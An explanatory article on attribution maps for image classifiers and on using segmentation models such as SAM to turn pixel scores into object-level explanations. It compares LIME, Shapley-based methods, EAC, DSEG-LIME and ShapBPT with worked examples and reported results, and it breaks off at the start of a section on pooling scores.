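# Explaining vision models with segmentation models, and testing whether highlighted regions match objects

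## What does an attribution map show, and what does a segmentation model add?

An image classifier takes an array of pixels and returns a score for each label it can give, such as 0.9 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog", without giving reasons for the scores. An attribution map tries to explain the output afterwards by giving every pixel a number meant to show that pixel's influence on it. People usually view these numbers as a layer of colour over the photograph, so the map is also called a saliency map or heatmap. The *explained model* is the classifier or detector whose output the map is meant to explain.

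A segmentation model, or segmenter, divides an image into regions and marks each with a *mask*, which is a yes-or-no label for every pixel. General-purpose segmenters such as Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) can do this even for kinds of images they weren't specially trained on. Researchers who explain vision models use segmenters because an attribution map holds evidence about the explained model but doesn't identify objects. People think in objects, so they can use a statement like "the cat's ears raised the score" but not fifty thousand coloured dots.

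### Three families of maps, on one photograph

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) compared several methods on a single photograph of a cat and a dog. Each method was run once for the label "tiger cat" and once for "boxer", a breed of dog. A useful map should differ between the two labels.

Gradient methods measure how much the score would change if a pixel changed very slightly. They take little compute because one backward pass gives this number for every pixel. Guided Backpropagation, a refined gradient method, produces sharp, detailed maps of the cat-and-dog photograph, but its maps for "cat" and "boxer" are nearly the same. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) reports the same problem in another image of a cat and a dog, where plain gradients acted as an edge detector and marked both animals whatever the label. Part of the reason is that a classifier's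 probabilities sum to one, so erasing the dog lowers the probability of "dog" and changes that of "cat" as well. The dog's pixels therefore influence the cat score even though they are not evidence of a cat.

Gradients also vanish where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but the curve is flat from $x = 1$ onwards. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, and $x$ gets no credit for a change that it alone caused. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$, usually plain black, fades it into the real image $x$ along a straight line, and adds up the gradients on the way:

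$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the explained model's score for the chosen label and $i$ is the pixel. The pixel scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness, so if the black image scores near zero, the map divides the whole "cat" score among the pixels. With a black baseline, however, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for any black pixel, so black pixels get no credit. On a photograph of a black beetle, Kapishnikov and colleagues found the credit on the bright background and none at the centre of the beetle. They avoided this by using a black and a white baseline together.

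Grad-CAM works from the network's internal activations. Late in a convolutional network the image has become a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern such as a part of an object. Grad-CAM weights each feature map $A^k$ by the average gradient of the class score $y^c$ over its $Z$ cells, sums the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

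Now the "cat" map covers the cat and leaves out the dog, and the "boxer" map does the reverse. But the maps have low resolution. In VGG, one of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues explained, the last grid measures 14 by 14, and software stretches those 196 values over the whole photograph. The resulting blob doesn't show why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. The cat's stripes appeared only when the researchers multiplied the blob by the Guided Backpropagation picture.

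Perturbation methods alter the image, run the model again and record how the score changes, without using the model's internals. The simplest version slides a grey patch across the image. On the cat-and-dog photograph, it produces much the same map as Grad-CAM but takes orders of magnitude more computation.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME that hides irregular regions instead of patches. LIME cuts the image into superpixels, small areas of similar colour, and makes many copies of the photograph, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out. The explained model scores every copy. LIME then fits a linear model to the results,

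$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i$$

where $z'_i$ is 1 if superpixel $i$ is visible and 0 if it is grey. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. The weight $\phi_i$ becomes the score of superpixel $i$, and the reader sees only the few that matter most (ten, in the image examples of Ribeiro and colleagues).

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) kept the linear form but took the weights from game theory. Their method, SHAP, is based on the Shapley value, which is the average amount a region raises the score when the regions of a hidden image are revealed one at a time, taken over every possible order. In an example with invented numbers, the score for the cat is 0 with nothing visible, 0.5 with only the head, 0.1 with only the body, and 0.9 with both. If the head is revealed first, it adds 0.5 and the body then adds 0.4.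 If the body is revealed first, it adds 0.1 and the head then adds 0.8. The averages are 0.65 for the head and 0.25 for the body, which sum to 0.9.

With $d$ regions there are $2^d$ combinations of visible and hidden regions, which is over a quadrillion for fifty regions, so in practice software uses a sample of them. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression recovers the Shapley values under one particular weighting of the copies, though LIME's own rule-of-thumb weighting does not recover them.

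Attribution methods can disagree even about a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where the inputs go from a baseline of zero to values of 1 and 3, and the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients credits the whole increase to $x_1$, because the smaller input sets the output. Shapley averaging credits half to each input, because neither can raise the output alone. They regard the choice between these answers as somewhat subjective, and it is hard to see what fact about the function would settle it. An attribution map therefore shows influence as its method defines it.

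### Why pixel scores are hard to read

Integrated Gradients produces scattered pixel scores. When Kapishnikov and colleagues examined an image of a cat and a dog, they found pixels with positive and negative scores mixed together, although the scores summed to a positive number in a box around the cat and a negative number in a box around the dog. They also built artificial functions of two pixels that peak when both pixels have the value 127 and drop sharply if either changes slightly. Both pixels matter equally at the peak, but Integrated Gradients gave one of them a score of zero in some runs because the path from the baseline passes through inputs where the function behaves in unrelated ways. They concluded that scores for single pixels are unreliable and that sums over regions are steadier.

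Grad-CAM has the opposite problem. Its scores are smooth because they are coarse, so the edge of a blob is a poor guide to where the evidence stops. A common next step is to keep only the part of the map above a threshold, called the *highlighted region*. Selvaraju and colleagues set the threshold at 15% of the maximum. If the highlighted region covers a cat's head and a strip of floor, the model may have used both, or it may have used only the head, with the floor included because the map is coarse.

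The word "head" doesn't appear in any of these maps, so the viewer has to supply it. In this *grounding step*, people turn pixel-level evidence into a statement about things in the picture. They do it by eye, mostly without noticing. They have little choice because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, nobody can make sense of a prediction from hundreds or thousands of separate weights.

Superpixels were an early way to automate the grounding step. Algorithms such as SLIC and Quickshift group neighbouring pixels by colour and position. LIME relies on every pixel belonging to exactly one group, as *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) explains. But colour is a poor guide to objects, so a ginger-and-white cat can be split into a dozen pieces, one of which includes part of a sofa. *LIMEcraft* (2021), a study that began with medical images, found the division unacceptable when one object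 partly covers another or when the image is noisy, and attributed the problem to the lack of any semantic understanding of the image.

### What SAM does

*Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) introduces SAM, a model that returns a mask for whatever is indicated by a prompt of one or more points, a rough box, or another mask. A large encoder processes the image once. A small decoder then combines the result with the prompt and produces a mask in about 50 milliseconds, so trying many prompts on one image is fast. A single point is often ambiguous, since a point on a shirt may mean the shirt or the person wearing it. SAM therefore returns three masks, which tend to correspond to a whole, a part and a subpart, each with a confidence score. The score is SAM's estimate of *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that the mask and the true region share divided by the total area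 they cover.

SAM can also run in an automatic mode that needs no clicks. Software lays a grid of 32 by 32 points over the image, prompts SAM with each of the 1,024 points, and collects the masks. It then discards duplicates, masks with low confidence, and masks whose outline shifts when the threshold for including a pixel changes slightly. About a hundred masks per image remain. Mintun and colleagues ran this on 11 million photographs and obtained 1.1 billion masks.

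Besides differing in quality from superpixels, these masks can nest, with an ear inside a head and the head inside a cat, and they do not have to cover every pixel. They also come without names, so SAM can separate a cat from a dog without identifying either. The annotators who produced the early training masks were asked to favour objects they could name, but Mintun and colleagues did not collect the names, and they tested text prompts only in a preliminary experiment.

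### SAM 2, SAM 3 and names for objects

*SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to video. The model keeps a memory of earlier frames, so it can follow an object after a user clicks on it in one of them. On a still image the memory is empty and SAM 2 behaves like SAM, so for someone explaining a classifier of photographs, the main differences are that SAM 2 is more accurate and six times faster.

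SAM 3 matters more here because it accepts text prompts. Meta's *New Segment Anything Models Make it Easier to Detect Objects* (November 2025) describes how a user types a short phrase and gets a cut-out of every matching object. The phrase must be a noun, optionally with a modifier, such as "striped cat". The user can also give an example, either instead of the phrase or alongside it. A box around one dog returns all the dogs, whereas a box given to SAM or SAM 2 returns one object.

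*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) separates recognizing a thing from outlining it, because recognition benefits from the context of the whole image, while outlining is local. One component, the presence token, estimates the probability that the named thing is in the image. Each candidate region gets a separate score for how well it matches, assuming the thing is there, and the region's final score is the product of the two. So if a user types "boat" for a photograph without one, SAM 3 can return no mask, whereas a point prompt to the original SAM always produces one.

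On LVIS, a benchmark with a large vocabulary of objects, SAM 3 reached a mask precision score of 48.8, against 38.5 for the best earlier system. However, the words used to name objects can be ambiguous. Carion and colleagues give the examples of "mouse", which can mean the animal or the device, and "mirror", which may or may not include the frame. Whether a highlighted region lies on the mirror can therefore depend on whether the frame counts as part of it.

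The newest release is SAM 3.1, a drop-in replacement for SAM 3 dated 27 March 2026. According to Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), it tracks up to 16 objects in one pass and doubles the speed on videos with a moderate number of objects. These gains are for video, so the account of SAM 3 on still images still applies. According to the same page, SAM 3 does poorly on specialist terms such as "platelet" without further training, and it does not support long descriptions.

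The names that a segmentation model adds to an explanation come from outside the explained model. Suppose someone types "ear", SAM 3 outlines the ears, and the pixels inside have high attribution scores. In the sentence "the classifier relied on the ears", the concept "ear" was chosen by a person and located by SAM 3. The pixel scores came from the explained model through an attribution method, but none of this establishes that the model treats an ear as a unit.

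### Faithfulness and plausibility

A classifier might recognise boats by the water around them. If nearly every boat in its training photographs is afloat, water predicts the label "boat" about as well as a hull does. A feature that predicts the label in the data without being part of the object is called a *shortcut*. For a photograph of a sailing boat on a lake, an attribution map that highlights the lake would be right about this classifier, even though it looks like a mistake. A map that highlights the hull and sail would look more sensible but would be wrong about what the classifier uses.

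*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what the explained model used. *Plausibility* is how sensible the explanation looks to a person. The lake map is faithful but implausible, and the hull map is plausible but unfaithful. Ribeiro and colleagues use a limited version of faithfulness called local fidelity, which requires the explanation to match the model's behaviour on inputs close to the one being explained. They note that complete faithfulness would generally require a full description of the model.

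The boat classifier is invented, but "Why Should I Trust You?" reports a real shortcut of this kind in text. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them in the atheism class. An explanation built to look reasonable would have hidden that reliance.

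An odd-looking map does not prove that the model uses a shortcut either. Sundararajan and colleagues show a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where Integrated Gradients attributes part of the prediction to the leaf. The leaf may well have contributed to the prediction, but the attribution method could also be at fault. They report that they could not think of an empirical test that reliably distinguishes a problem with the model from a problem with the method.

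A segmenter can introduce errors of its own. It may miss the lake or merge it with the sky, but even accurate masks can mislead. Suppose the faithful map is a smear over the water that spills onto the hull, and software replaces the smear with the best-defined mask it touches. The result could be a perfect outline of the boat, with the evidence about the water gone. The precision would come from SAM, whose outlines have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answer. Better-drawn regions also don't help when the evidence has no outline. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no set of superpixels can express.

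### Four uses of a segmenter

Researchers use segmentation models in four ways, and how much the segmenter can distort an explanation depends on where it enters the process. First, segments can replace LIME's superpixels as the units that an explanation scores, as Explain Any Concept does with SAM's masks. Second, researchers can add up an existing map's pixel scores within each segment, much as XRAI does with regions from an older algorithm. Third, the map's highest-scoring points can serve as the clicks that prompt SAM to produce a mask. Fourth, researchers can test the map against the segments by measuring how closely the highlighted region matches an object's outline.

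## How can segments serve as the units that an explanation scores?

LIME and SHAP both score regions by hiding them, and neither method depends on where the regions come from. SAM's masks can therefore replace superpixels without changing the rest of the procedure. The choice of regions still affects the result, because a region is the smallest thing that can be scored. If the regions are a boat and a lake, for example, the explanation cannot score the flag on the boat's mast separately.

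### LIME with segments

Suppose a segmenter divides a photograph of a sailing boat into three segments: the hull, the sail and the water. Each segment can be visible or hidden, so the photograph has eight possible versions. The model being explained gives each version a score for "boat". The scores in this example are invented.

| Visible segments | Score for "boat" |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| sail | 0.1 |
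| hull | 0.2 |
| water | 0.3 |
| hull and sail | 0.3 |
| sail and water | 0.5 |
| hull and water | 0.7 |
| all three | 0.9 |

This classifier uses the water shortcut. Water alone scores higher than the hull alone, and adding water to the hull raises the score from 0.2 to 0.7.

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out exactly what LIME does with such scores under its default settings. The software makes 1,000 copies of the image, tosses a fair coin for every segment in each copy, and replaces the hidden segments with their own average colour. The linear fit then chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

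$$\sum_{i} \pi_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j} \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the score of copy $i$, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if segment $j$ is visible in that copy and 0 if it is hidden. The $\lambda$ term is a penalty on large coefficients and makes little difference with this many copies. The weight $\pi_i$ depends only on how many of the $d$ segments are visible. If that number is $v_i$, then

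$$\pi_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{v_i/d}\,\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad \nu = 0.25$$

With three segments, the full photograph has weight 1, a copy with one segment hidden has 0.76, a copy with two hidden has 0.24, and the blank copy has almost zero. The fit for the boat correctly ranks water first for this classifier, with coefficients of about 0.53 for the water, 0.35 for the hull and 0.18 for the sail.

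If all eight versions counted equally, each coefficient would be a difference of averages, and the three would be 0.30, 0.15 and 0.45. The four versions with water average 0.6 and the four without it average 0.15, so water's coefficient would be 0.45.

Garreau and Mardaoui used this kind of calculation to show how the partition changes the credit each segment gets. Their artificial model outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is lit and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies in one segment, that segment gets a coefficient of 1. If the shape is spread over $p$ segments, each gets about $1/2^{p-1}$ when $\nu$ is large, because the model outputs 1 only in copies where all $p$ segments are visible. When one of them is visible, the other $p-1$ are all visible with probability $1/2^{p-1}$, and when it is hidden, the output is always 0.

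So if a shape is cut in two, each piece gets half the credit, even if one is only a sliver. If it is cut into five, each piece gets 1/16, and together they get less than a third of what the intact shape would. Garreau and Mardaoui regard the even split as sensible, since every piece is necessary. But this way of dividing credit is also an argument for segments that follow objects, because a superpixel algorithm that cuts a cat into a dozen pieces can make the cat look unimportant, at least if the model needs most of the pieces at once.

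The replacement colour matters as well. An important segment can have a coefficient near zero if the replacement closely resembles what it covers. For example, a cloudless sky hardly changes when it is filled with its own average colour. With SAM's masks, filling a boat with its average colour also leaves a boat-shaped patch.

Garreau and Mardaoui also found that, for smooth models, LIME's coefficients resemble the sums of Integrated Gradients scores over the same superpixels. They listed the top five superpixels by each method and divided the number of superpixels on both lists by the number on either list. The result was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, but 0.35 for InceptionV3, a large image classifier, where chance would give about 0.05. Hiding regions and adding up pixel scores are therefore related methods, but on a large network they often select different regions.

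### Shapley values on the same segments

The Shapley value's average over all orders has a compact formula. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ segments and $v(S)$ the score when only the segments in $S$ are visible. Then segment $i$ gets

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

For three segments, the weights are 1/3 when segment $i$ appears first, 1/6 for each of the two cases where it appears second, and 1/3 when it appears last. Adding the water raises the score by 0.3 when the image is blank, 0.5 when only the hull is present, 0.4 when only the sail is present, and 0.6 when both are present. Its Shapley value is $0.3/3 + 0.5/6 + 0.4/6 + 0.6/3 = 0.45$. The same calculation gives 0.30 for the hull and 0.15 for the sail, and the three values add up to 0.9, the score of the whole photograph. LIME's default coefficients add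 up to 1.06, so they are not shares of that score.

The Shapley values here match the equally weighted LIME fit because no effect in the example depends on all three segments at once. If the score were 1 when all three segments were visible and 0 otherwise, each segment would have a Shapley value of 1/3 and an equally weighted LIME coefficient of 1/4.

The ranking can also change when only the segmentation changes. Water is clearly the top segment when the segmenter separates the hull from the sail, but if it returns the whole boat as one mask, the boat and the water each score 0.45. The classifier is the same in both cases, yet a reader would probably suspect a shortcut sooner from the first explanation than from the second.

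*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) lists superpixels, patches, object proposals and semantic masks as possible units for Shapley values. It also cites earlier work on the limits of Shapley values, especially when features depend on one another and readers interpret the values as causes. Water and hulls depend on one another in photographs. Half of the versions in the table show some of the boat without water or water without any boat, and the classifier may have been trained on few such images.

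### Explain Any Concept

*Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduced EAC, the first method to combine SAM with Shapley values. EAC runs SAM on the image and treats each mask as an unnamed "concept". It then estimates a Shapley value for each mask and shows the user the masks with the highest values.

The difficulty is the amount of computation. Sun and colleagues used 50,000 random samples per image, and running the explained model on that many masked copies took more than 24 hours for a single image. They therefore replaced it with a surrogate, a small model that imitates the explained model on versions of one photograph. The last layer of a classifier turns a list of internal features into scores for the labels. EAC keeps an exact copy of this layer, $f_{fc}$, and trains a simple linear network $h$ to supply its input:

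$$f'(b) = f_{fc}(h(b))$$

Here $b$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which masks are visible. The explained model scores a limited number of masked copies of the image, $h$ learns to reproduce those scores, and EAC then computes the Shapley values from the surrogate $f'$. EAC trains a new surrogate for each image. The values describe the explained model only to the extent that the surrogate agrees with it.

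Sun and colleagues evaluated EAC on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, with insertion and deletion tests. An insertion test starts from a blank image and reveals regions from the most to the least important while recording the model's score for the label. A deletion test starts from the full image and removes regions in the same order. Each test's result is the area under the curve of the model's scores, here on a scale of 0 to 100. A good ranking should give a high area on insertion and a low one on deletion, though object-shaped regions make these areas harder to interpret. The closest competitors were LIME and DeepLIFT, a backpropagation method that compares a network's activations with those for a reference image.

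| Test | EAC | LIME | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, insertion (higher is better) | 83.40 | 76.64 | 75.24 |
| ImageNet, deletion (lower is better) | 23.80 | 25.31 | 25.26 |
| COCO, insertion (higher is better) | 83.40 | 79.03 | 78.20 |
| COCO, deletion (lower is better) | 16.64 | 17.34 | 17.03 |

EAC wins all four comparisons, but by much less on deletion than on insertion. The paper's text describes DeepLIFT as the second-best method on insertion, 8.2 points behind EAC on ImageNet, but its table shows LIME in second place, 6.8 points behind.

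It is hard to say how much of the lead is due to SAM, because the competing methods scored superpixels and EAC also differed from LIME in its surrogate and its use of Shapley values. Sun and colleagues tested the surrogate separately, using SAM's masks throughout. On ImageNet, the full surrogate scored 81.78 on insertion and 12.47 on deletion, while an ordinary linear model scored 78.11 and 14.08. The gap on COCO insertion was wider, at 87.08 against 74.86. When the researchers trained the surrogate's last layer from scratch instead of copying it, insertion on ImageNet fell to 50.40, well below the linear model's score. Copying the layer evidently matters for this design, but on ImageNet the linear model scores nearly as well and takes 36 seconds per image instead of 245.

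The results for the linear model on SAM's masks (78.11) and LIME on superpixels (76.64) come from different experiments, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the masks alone, even though the two methods are otherwise nearly the same. EAC's own deletion score on ImageNet is 23.80 in one experiment and 12.47 in the other, so something else changed between them.

*Towards Explainable Image Classification* (Hasić, 2025) provides better evidence by reporting Shapley values computed by random sampling on superpixels. With Quickshift superpixels and ResNet-50, these scored 82.27 on insertion and 24.16 on deletion, almost the same as EAC. KernelSHAP, the Shapley baseline in the EAC paper, scored only 64.54 on insertion, also with superpixels and ResNet-50. Since both methods estimate the same kind of quantity, the 18-point difference suggests that the baseline's settings lowered its score.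 How the superpixel version compares with EAC depends on the model being explained. On insertion, EAC scores about 8 points higher for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and 12 points higher for ResNet-18, but 6 points lower for MobileNet-v2.

Hasić also describes Any Segment Explanation, which scores segments without a surrogate. It takes masks from both SAM and SAM 2, and adds one more segment for whatever they leave uncovered. A segment's score is the amount it raises the model's score when it appears alone on a blank image, plus the amount the model's score drops when only that segment is removed from the full image. For the boat, this gives 0.6 for the hull, 0.3 for the sail and 0.9 for the water, exactly twice the Shapley values. When there are many segments, the method needs far fewer runs of the model than computing Shapley values directly. The match would fail if some effect needed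 three segments together, and Hasić acknowledges that the method ignores how segments depend on one another.

On ResNet-50, Any Segment Explanation scored 91.10 on insertion and 8.99 on deletion, and took 1.6 seconds per image compared with 60 for EAC. These are large improvements, but the method should do well on both tests because it ranks segments by the first step of an insertion test plus the first step of a deletion test.

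Sun and colleagues also asked people which explanations they found easiest to understand. Six graduate students in related fields looked at 200 images, each with eight explanations in random order. Three students judged each image, and at least two of them agreed on 184 images. They chose EAC for 137 of those, and DeepLIFT came next with 13. In one example, EAC highlights a whole train where other methods pick out scattered pixels or a fragment. Sun and colleagues present this as a sign of both understandability and faithfulness, but it is good evidence only of understandability. The students had no way to know whether the classifier had used the train or the rails, and a complete outline of a train would look clearer to them either way.

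### DSEG-LIME

Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, made a smaller change. They kept LIME's sampling and linear fit and replaced only the superpixels, so their results are better evidence about the segments themselves. Their method, DSEG-LIME, must first remove the overlaps and gaps between SAM's masks, because LIME needs a partition.

SAM begins by segmenting the whole image from its usual grid of points. Software discards masks smaller than 500 pixels. It then measures the overlap of each pair of masks as a share of one mask's area,

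$$\text{overlap}(s_1, s_2) = \frac{|s_1 \cap s_2|}{|s_2|}$$

and when the share is high enough it files $s_2$ under $s_1$ as a part. The result is a tree in which a door belongs to a car and clothing belongs to a person. The first explanation uses only the masks at the top of the tree, so it scores the car and leaves out the door. Finally, a nearest-neighbour rule assigns any uncovered area to the closest segment.

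Each of these steps affects what can receive credit. A small but decisive object, such as a distant ball, may be removed by the size filter and become part of the grass around it. Filling gaps can attach a strip of background to an object. When Knab and colleagues raised the minimum segment size, fewer segments survived and the gaps grew. They settled on 500 pixels as a compromise, which left an average of about 21 segments per image.

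An optional second pass splits the highest-scoring segments into their parts and runs LIME again. Knab and colleagues give the example of a horse-zebra cross that a classifier labels "zebra". The first pass highlights the whole animal, which explains little, while the second highlights the areas with zebra-like markings.

In the main experiment, Knab and colleagues explained the predictions of EfficientNetB4, an ImageNet classifier, on 100 selected images. For comparison, they also generated superpixels with four older algorithms, which they adjusted to produce about as many regions as SAM. Each explanation consisted of at most three segments. The results below are for standard LIME and include average ratings from a user study.

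| | SAM masks (DSEG) | SLIC | Quickshift | Felzenszwalb | Watershed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the image highlighted | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Label stays when only the highlighted segments remain (images out of 100) | 77 | 74 | 68 | 71 | 79 |
| Label changes when the highlighted segments disappear (images out of 100) | 72 | 39 | 33 | 43 | 44 |
| Incremental deletion (lower is better) | 1.12 | 0.81 | 1.57 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
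| Average user rating (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 3.01 | 1.99 | 3.25 | 2.59 |

The big difference is in the third row, where removing DSEG's segments changed the label in 72 images, compared with 44 for the best of the older algorithms. On the preservation test in the row above, Watershed did slightly better than DSEG, with 79 images to 77. With standard LIME, DSEG also did worse than both SLIC and Watershed on incremental deletion, which removes segments one at a time in order of importance. But with three modified versions of LIME that sample or fit differently, DSEG's score fell to between 0.44 and 0.50, better than any of the older algorithms.

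DSEG's explanations cover more of the image, and removing more of an image makes a change of label more likely. This gives DSEG some advantage on deletion, but area can't be the whole reason, because SLIC covers more than Watershed and does worse. In the second pass, which used parts as the units, DSEG's explanations still covered 0.16 of the image, but removing them changed the label in only 45 images, not far above SLIC's 39. Preservation also fell, from 77 to 63. Much of DSEG's advantage seems to come from removing a whole object at once, which leaves the classifier with little to recognise.

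The advantage also depends on the model being explained. For ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, removing DSEG's segments changed the label in 67 images, and removing SLIC's changed it in 64. For ResNet-101 the numbers were 56 and 40, and for a vision transformer they were 82 and 74.

Knab and colleagues also compared DSEG with EAC, using 50 images and a ResNet. Both methods use SAM, so they differ mainly in scoring. EAC's explanations covered 11% of the image and DSEG's covered 25%. Even so, the ResNet kept its label in 35 images when shown only EAC's segments, compared with 20 for DSEG. Removing the segments changed the label in 38 images for EAC and 27 for DSEG. EAC was slower, taking 327 seconds per image compared with 8 for DSEG. The comparison shows that good masks don't make up for a weaker scoring method, although Knab and colleagues point out that EAC's surrogate uses part of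 the explained model's internals, which should help it here and which restricts the models it can explain.

In the user study, 87 people rated five explanations for each of 20 images. Of these participants, 59 came through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 28 were people near the research group. DSEG received the top rating in 1,042 of 1,740 cases, or 60%. Participants arranged the images by how well they "best explain the concept", followed by the classifier's label. For a photograph labelled "airplane", the natural answer is the picture that shows an airplane, whatever the classifier used. The study therefore measured plausibility, and its ratings only partly fit the faithfulness results. Watershed matched or beat DSEG on preservation and incremental deletion, but its average rating was 2.59.

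In one failure that Knab and colleagues report, SAM returned an image of a hermit crab on sand as a single segment, so LIME had nothing to compare. More often, the problem is that a segment is accurate but too large. Andres and Del Ser (2025), in *D-CRISP*, warn that a segment may combine relevant and irrelevant pixels, which the explanation then cannot separate. Their method for object detectors masks randomly chosen superpixels in some copies of the image, and in others it masks random blocks placed without regard to the image's content. It weights each copy's mask by the detector's output on that copy, then averages the weighted masks to get a map of pixel scores. The random blocks cut across the segments, so two halves of one segment can receive different scores. However, the result is again a heatmap, which still needs a grounding step.

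### Overlapping masks and the alternative of a tree

Overlap is a more serious problem for Shapley values than for LIME, because Shapley values are defined using an image for every set of visible segments. EAC forms each image by showing the chosen masks and hiding the rest. If a cat's mask is chosen but the mask for its ear is not, the ear's pixels must be both shown and hidden.

*MorphoSHAP* (2026), which scores nested shapes instead of SAM's masks, treats a pixel as visible if at least one active shape contains it. This rule is consistent, but it affects how credit is divided between nested shapes. Suppose the ear alone scores 0.4 and the cat, with its ear, scores 0.9. If the cat is added first, the ear adds nothing, so the ear's Shapley value is 0.2, half of what it scores alone, and the cat's is 0.7. Readers comparing the two values need to know that the cat's includes some credit for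 its ear.

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, object to SAM's masks because they overlap and leave gaps, and because SAM doesn't arrange them into wholes and parts. They add that EAC computes its values once, on the initial masks, so no later step can recover an important detail that SAM misses. They want a method that can refine regions during the explanation, wherever the explained model turns out to be sensitive.

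Their alternative is a binary partition tree. It starts with every pixel as its own region and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

$$\text{dist}(T_i, T_j) = \text{clr}^2 \cdot \text{area} \cdot \sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

where all three quantities refer to the merged region and $\text{clr}^2$ is the sum of its squared colour ranges. Small regions of even colour merge first. After the last merge a single region covers the image, and the record of merges is a tree in which every region above the pixels has exactly two parts. No two branches overlap, and nothing is left out.

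The tree also reduces the number of combinations to consider, through a variant of the Shapley value called the Owen value. The idea is that regions in a distant branch appear all together or not at all. For a pixel $i$ in region $T$, with $T_1$ the half that contains $i$, $T_2$ the other half, and $Q$ the regions already visible,

$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2,\, T_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q,\, T_1)$$

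The value is the average of two cases, one with the other half visible and one with it hidden. The same rule then applies inside $T_1$. When the splitting stops, the method divides the region's effect on the score evenly among its pixels.

In the boat example, a tree might join the hull and sail into a boat and then join the boat with the water. Scoring the water then takes only two comparisons: adding it to a blank image (0.3) and adding it to the whole boat (0.6). Their average is 0.45, which happens to equal the Shapley value. The saving is small with three segments but grows quickly as segments are added. In an eight-unit example from Rashid and colleagues, one unit's Owen value requires 8 comparisons, while the full Shapley formula would require 128.

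ShapBPT starts with the whole image and repeatedly splits the region with the highest total value. Each split takes two runs of the model being explained, and ShapBPT stops after a fixed number of runs. SHAP's Partition Explainer, an existing tool, works the same way but cuts the image into rectangles. Each further level of splits requires roughly four times as many runs to explore every branch, so it helps if a few cuts are enough to isolate an object.

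ShapBPT's regions still come from colour, as superpixels do. LIME can't correct a bad superpixel, whereas ShapBPT can correct a bad merge by splitting the region again, though each correction uses part of the budget. The explanation is still a map, although one with sharp edges, so it needs a grounding step like any other map. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) also builds on Owen values, and argues that some of the axioms behind the Shapley value suit images poorly and need reformulating.

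ShapBPT mostly did better than the version with rectangles on insertion and deletion tests. With ResNet-50 and 574 ImageNet photographs, the rectangles were slightly better on insertion and worse on deletion. With Swin, a vision transformer, ShapBPT came first on both tests. Rashid and colleagues also built an artificial model whose score is the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible, so the correct explanation is known. On this model, ShapBPT beat the rectangles at every budget they compared, and the rectangles needed a much larger budget to reach similar results.

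None of these experiments includes EAC or DSEG-LIME. Rashid and colleagues did try SAM's masks within LIME, and found them better than Quickshift superpixels but much slower to produce. As future work, they suggest converting SAM's masks into a proper tree by painting them from largest to smallest and then merging neighbours. Their objection is sound about what Owen values require, but their experiments don't show whether a colour-based tree gives more faithful explanations than SAM's masks.

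Rashid and colleagues ended with a preference study that they call small and preliminary. Twenty graduate students who knew machine learning, but not explanation methods in depth, each ranked four maps for each of four photographs. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the 80 rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and the rectangle version in 6%. The preference for ShapBPT over the rectangle version was clear (p = 0.00008), but its preferences over Grad-CAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092) missed the usual 5% threshold. The students said they liked how ShapBPT's maps looked, because they were crisp and had little noise or blur.

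## How is an existing pixel map turned into scores for objects?

Explaining a photograph by hiding its segments can take hundreds or thousands of runs of the model being explained. It takes much less computation to make an attribution map once and then combine, or pool, the pixel scores inside each segment. Pooling also avoids running the model on images with holes where objects used to be. But if the map gives high scores to the wrong pixels, the segment scores will be wrong too.

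### Sum, mean and share

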